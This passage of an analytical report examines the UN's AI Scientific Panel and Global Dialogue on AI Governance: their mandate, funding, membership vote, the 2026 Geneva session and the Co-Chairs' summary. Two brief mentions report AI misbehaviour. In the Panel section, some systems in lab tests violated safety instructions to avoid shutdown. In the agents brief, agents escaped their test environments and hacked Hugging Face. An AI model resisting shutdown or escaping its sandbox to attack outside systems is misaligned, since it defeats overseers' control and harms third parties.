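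Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. The resolution's strongest verb, "requires", applies only to candidates for the Panel. The Assembly "requests" work from the Secretary-General, "invites" its President to appoint Co-Chairs, and "encourages" donors to contribute. The resolution places no duty on governments or AI companies. The United States nevertheless stated for the record that it regards the Panel as a "non-binding" scientific process and that it rejects efforts by global bodies to gain undue influence over AI governance.

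### Who pays

In paragraph 10, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system. In paragraph 11, it encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, including for travel by participants from developing countries. The contributions must be public.

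Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official read out a cost estimate, which the UN transcript gives as $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. The estimate left out travel and daily allowances, which the Secretariat assumed donors would pay for. It also left out the Panel's and the Dialogue's meetings, because nobody had yet decided their format and the official could not estimate their cost. The Secretariat might therefore ask the Assembly's budget committee for more money for 2026, and its ability to carry out the resolution would depend on having enough cash. The United Kingdom called it regrettable that states could not know the full cost before adopting the text.

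The UN's "existing resources" were also shrinking. In December 2025 the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than the year before, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). Camelli and de Mooij reported in January 2026 that the UN had allocated no new money from that budget to the Dialogue, which left the Dialogue reliant on donors and existing UN staff.

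Several early commentators worried about this dependence. Chatham House noted that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the expected secretariat, would apparently rely on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, wanted clear criteria for vetting such money and rules to stop large sponsors from using it to gain political influence. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity.

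Paragraph 11 only partly addresses these concerns. If an AI company paid for the Panel's travel, for example, publication would let outsiders see this and ask whether it affected the Panel's report. But the paragraph does not cap donations, exclude any donor or specify when and where the UN must publish donations. The conflict-of-interest rules in paragraph 2 apply to the Panel's members and candidates, not to its funders.

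Money also affects who can serve. AEI pointed out that Panel members are unpaid, and that experts in poorer countries may already have few resources in their jobs. The Secretariat's assumption about travel adds to the difficulty, because a member whose employer cannot pay for the trip may need a donor to attend. Iran regretted that the resolution did not create the fellowships that the G77 and China had requested.

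### How long the Dialogue's mandate lasts

Some experts believe the Dialogue's mandate runs out after 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 forum at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants, whom it does not name, contrasted the Panel's three-year remit with a Dialogue "currently mandated to convene only once more".

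There are two arguments for this reading. Paragraph 6 gives a place and a year for only two sessions. Under paragraph 12, the "continuation" of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the review of the Compact, which could imply that the terms lapse unless the Assembly renews them.

Most of the text suggests that the Dialogue would continue even if the Assembly never held the discussion mentioned in paragraph 12. Paragraph 5 convenes the Dialogue "annually", with no end date. Paragraph 6 says that it will "initially" meet in the two named places, a word that makes little sense unless other sessions follow. The discussion in paragraph 12 is optional, so it would be strange if skipping it ended an annual meeting. The Assembly can already change or abolish its own bodies at any time, so paragraph 12 gives it no new power and mainly identifies the review as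 an occasion to raise the question.

The contrast with the Panel is also mistaken, because the three-year term applies to the Panel's members rather than to the Panel itself, and paragraph 12 treats the Panel and the Dialogue alike. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, so their terms run until early 2029 and they should produce an annual report in 2028. Paragraph 1(e) requires the Panel to present that report at the Dialogue, which it could not do if the Dialogue's last session were in 2027.

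The Panel's future is, if anything, less certain than the Dialogue's. In paragraph 3, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General for one open call and one list of 40 names, and no paragraph explicitly provides for choosing their successors. The UN FAQ calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism, and the UN's page on the Dialogue describes a meeting held "each year". These descriptions show how the Secretariat understands the resolution, but they do not bind the Assembly.

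The forum's participants were right in a practical sense, because the Dialogue has no scheduled session after May 2027. Under the rule of alternation, the next would be in Geneva in 2028, but the resolution does not assign anyone to choose a conference to attach it to or to find the money.

States could settle the matter at the review, but they may give it little time. The Compact also covers internet access, data and digital public infrastructure. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) wrote in September 2026 that states had yet to decide the review's scope. Schoemaker, who works at the UN University's policy research centre, thought this little-noticed procedural decision could largely determine the UN's role in governing technology.

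### Reservations and early assessments

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but several delegations had reservations. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution because it had already rejected the Pact for the Future. This meant that it let the text pass but did not accept it. The United States dissociated itself from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. The EU welcomed the result but described the negotiation as "tougher than expected" and was "not entirely satisfied" with the text. Iran complained that the resolution had largely disregarded the priorities of the G77 and China, including a plenary of governments.

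AEI raised a different objection to the development goals. It asked whether the new bodies were meant to produce the best research on safe AI or to distribute the technology's benefits, and doubted that the same rules could do both. This is a fairer criticism of the Dialogue than of the Panel, because paragraph 4 makes the development goals an aim of the Dialogue. The Panel's mandate in paragraph 1 does not mention the goals, and it covers opportunities, risks and impacts without ranking them.

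Mishra and Manger thought the Dialogue would put more than 100 countries, many of them excluded from earlier AI initiatives, on an equal footing. The resolution opens the Dialogue to every government but is vaguer about everyone else's role. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes non-governmental participation as "more limited". Paragraph 5 provides for a multi-stakeholder plenary but does not specify who may register or speak. Iran argued that paragraphs 5, 6 and 8 must respect the established prerogatives of states, and that other participants should have only a supporting role. The Co-Chairs therefore have to decide in practice how much say companies and civil society groups get.

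Chatham House and AEI questioned whether the Panel and the Dialogue could respond quickly enough to a sudden AI crisis. The Panel can issue a thematic brief at any time, but the resolution has no procedure for calling an emergency session of the Dialogue. The UN FAQ calls the Panel an "early-warning system". That function was in the February outline but is not in the adopted text.

The hardest objection to answer is that the new bodies may have little power over the countries and companies that lead in AI. Chatham House judged the bodies "mostly powerless", although it thought they could help set the global agenda and that non-binding norms can still have influence. AEI argued that any decisions would be ineffective if the United States or China withdrew. China welcomed both bodies at the adoption meeting, but in the same statement promoted its own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.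 *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) observed that the UN lacks the authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments.

The Panel can publish without the consent of either government, so its limited access to information is a more serious weakness than their opposition. It works from existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to request data from governments or AI companies. It can obtain a company's unpublished safety test results only if the company chooses to share them.

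## September 2025 to December 2026: how the terms have been carried out

The Dialogue launched on schedule in New York on 25 September 2025. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* describes the launch as an opportunity for states, UN agencies and others to share what they expected from the first session. Secretary-General António Guterres promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". The United States did not attend, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

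The day before, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The objection went well beyond the resolution, which gives the Dialogue no power to control anything. CSIS connects the objection to the Trump administration's wider strategy of getting other countries to adopt American technology and standards. The administration saw international bodies as a source of burdensome rules and an opening for Chinese influence.

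China supported a global framework and warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In the Security Council, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes to mean American export controls. At the launch, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes", along with affordable financing and technology transfer. The group was still asking for more than it had won in August, since the resolution guarantees only a Co-Chairs' summary from each session.

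American companies did take part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for private investment to close gaps between countries, and Meta encouraged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan. CSIS concluded that Washington's rejection made the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading AI power.

### The vote on the Panel

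More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the list of 40 reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

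The United States called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. Digital Watch records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Among the supporters, the EU and the United Kingdom stressed scientific independence, while China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work.

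The United States objected to having a Panel at all, although six months earlier it had let the Assembly create one without a vote. It had recorded reservations then, so its vote on the appointments reflected an existing disagreement more than a change of mind. None of its main allies voted with it. A majority was enough to appoint the Panel, but the common understandings due in 2027 may need American agreement.

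Ukraine's complaint was an early test of the rules on conflicts of interest, which do not disqualify anyone. The Assembly appointed all 40 people on the list.

The cap of two members per nationality affected the Panel's makeup. The membership list published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their selection meets the resolution's requirement for balance between the two posts.

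### Six months of consultations

The President of the Assembly appointed Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both permanent representatives to the UN, as Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue. At their first consultation, on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 and China repeated its demand for "a strong intergovernmental foundation". It also asked for technology transfer, particularly from developed to developing countries.

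The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, as Aneja and Gupta reported. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

People chose whether to write in, so these rankings do not measure public opinion. They do suggest why the two priorities may fare differently in 2027. Developing countries form a large majority of UN members, and only governments will negotiate the common understandings. Capacity-building therefore starts with an advantage over safety, even though safety had wider support among the other groups.

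The Co-Chairs grouped the seven subjects in paragraph 4 into four themes, which the United Nations lists as AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. They placed open-source AI under AI divides and human oversight under human rights. They kept all seven subjects, but put safety in the same theme as the compatibility of different countries' approaches. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the Co-Chairs had to choose these groupings carefully to keep the support of all member states.

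### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the UN. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Co-Chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, both give 4,200 participants and about 170 countries. Neither explains why its figures are higher.

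As planned, the Dialogue took place alongside AI for Good, the summit of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The summit opened on the Dialogue's second day. The ITU had held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" at the 2025 summit, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) suggested that the resulting "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" could be useful input for the new UN Dialogue.

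Four days before the Dialogue, the ITU's Secretary-General helped launch another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, the heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. The commission gave company leaders regular seats beside heads of state, which the resolution does not do. It did not constrain the Dialogue, a concern the G77 and China had raised in 2025 about existing UN initiatives.

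Guterres opened the session by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for having AI write software with little human checking. He proposed a child safety pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the resolution excludes military AI from the Dialogue's work. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that drafted the UN Charter.

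The UN timetable for the first morning gave one hour to the Panel's report, two to governments and one to other stakeholders. In the afternoon, the discussions of AI's opportunities and of AI divides ran at the same time, so a delegate who had come alone could attend only one. This mattered most to the small missions that the divides theme was meant to help.

The United States took part this time, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. At the adoption meeting, the United States had said it wanted discussion, not negotiation. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

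EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found a divide over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did those of Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. These omissions are weak evidence of opposition, because a group statement can leave out something its members support. Uruguay itself had spoken for the G77 and China in February. According to EJIL: Talk!, the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments was access to AI, along with the ability to govern it.

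At the Brookings forum later that month, several participants saw the session as a "glass-half-full outcome", and some thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

### What the Panel brought to the Dialogue

The Panel's first report was the main test of the link between the two bodies. Ressa told reporters on 1 July, the day of its release, that the members were appointed in February and wrote the text in about six weeks. Delegations then had five days to read almost 60 pages. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which allows extensive review of drafts. The Panel called its report "preliminary", and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow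 in 2027. The Dialogue's programme nevertheless listed the preliminary report as the annual report that the resolution requires.

The Panel described AI development as highly concentrated. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The Panel also cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It said that reliable methods for controlling autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

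These findings lead to what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The report recommends no policy in response, because the resolution requires the Panel to be non-prescriptive.

At the briefing, according to the UN's automatic transcript, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to test new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Another journalist objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without persuading governments to do enough about it. Bengio replied that the UN had given the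 political task to the Dialogue, and that scientists could still join policy debates outside the Panel.

The separation is harder to maintain in practice. Ressa said the report's "strongest directional claim" was that the most urgent change in governance is to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. A government could reasonably take that as advice. Ressa also told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", which left policy to the Dialogue. But the Geneva meeting ended with only the Co-Chairs' summary, and the Dialogue adopted no policy in the first year.

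The Panel has since shown that it can respond to events between annual reports. It had planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and in September it also published one on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months is too long to wait for emergency advice, but it is much shorter than the yearly cycle that some early critics feared would be too slow.

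### The challenge to the Panel's independence

The day after the Geneva session, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. They pointed out that the Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it had published no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat is also in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. The researchers did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel.

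The resolution's disclosure rules are so loose that the Panel may have followed them on both points. They are weak compared with those of the other bodies the researchers examined. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues also doubted the Panel's evidence. They argued that the Panel relied heavily on results from AI developers and groups close to them, even though it warned that AI companies conduct many of their own safety assessments. The Panel has no right to demand data, so this problem will be hard to avoid. They also criticised the Panel for smoothing over disagreements among its members. Ressa's account gives this some support. She called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation.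 That process guards against exaggeration, but it can also hide a well-founded minority view.

One of the researchers' questions was whether governments could filter the Panel's reports. The Panel answers this in its disclaimer, which says the Panel had "full discretion" over the content. It is unclear whether the Panel has replied to the points about funding, members' interests and the secretariat. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) and *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) instead criticize the substance of the UN's approach.

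### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
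2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these areas deals directly with testing or controlling advanced AI systems, although most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first and the Panel had warned that reliable control methods were lacking. The point about capacity does match the Panel's finding that access alone is not enough. But the G77 and China had argued much the same since January 2025, so the overlap does not prove that the Panel changed anyone's position.

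The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what states would have to settle in a detailed agreement. The third area also looks less secure than the Co-Chairs' wording suggests, because EJIL: Talk! found a divide over human rights.

Child protection is more promising. It stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In June, the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, had adopted a declaration calling for a safer digital space for minors. The United States might therefore object less to a common understanding on children than to one on global rules for AI.

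Civil society groups were less satisfied with how the session worked. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions praised the Co-Chairs for bringing in diverse participants but wrote that opportunities to engage directly with governments remained limited and that women, Indigenous Peoples and others were underrepresented. They asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas, confirm speakers properly, announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and give people who could not attend or speak a way to contribute.

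These complaints do not contradict the high attendance figures, because people admitted to the hall were not guaranteed a chance to speak or to question a minister. The coalitions had also asked for the summary to endorse a precautionary approach and bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, but neither is among the four areas of convergence.

### Preparing for New York

American opposition hardened again in September 2026. At a Security Council meeting on the risks of advanced AI on 23 September, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two countries had nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, so the United States was willing to cooperate on a specific risk outside a forum of all countries.

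Both powers were also building their own groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories after its June summit. New members that stayed involved in the UN process included Costa Rica, which had helped lead the 2025 negotiation, and El Salvador, whose ambassador was then co-chairing the Dialogue.

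EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 16 October the Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs for the second Dialogue. They had about six and a half months to prepare for the session on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, spent roughly as long on consultations, but only had to organise a meeting and summarise it. Williams and Cha must also get governments to agree on common understandings in time for the high-level review, which the Center on International Cooperation expects in September 2027.

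The civil society coalitions had urged the new Co-Chairs to use the Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two Dialogues, to consult more widely. On 12 November, the Center on International Cooperation still treated the main choices as open: the timetable, the themes, how to run the consultations and what they should produce.
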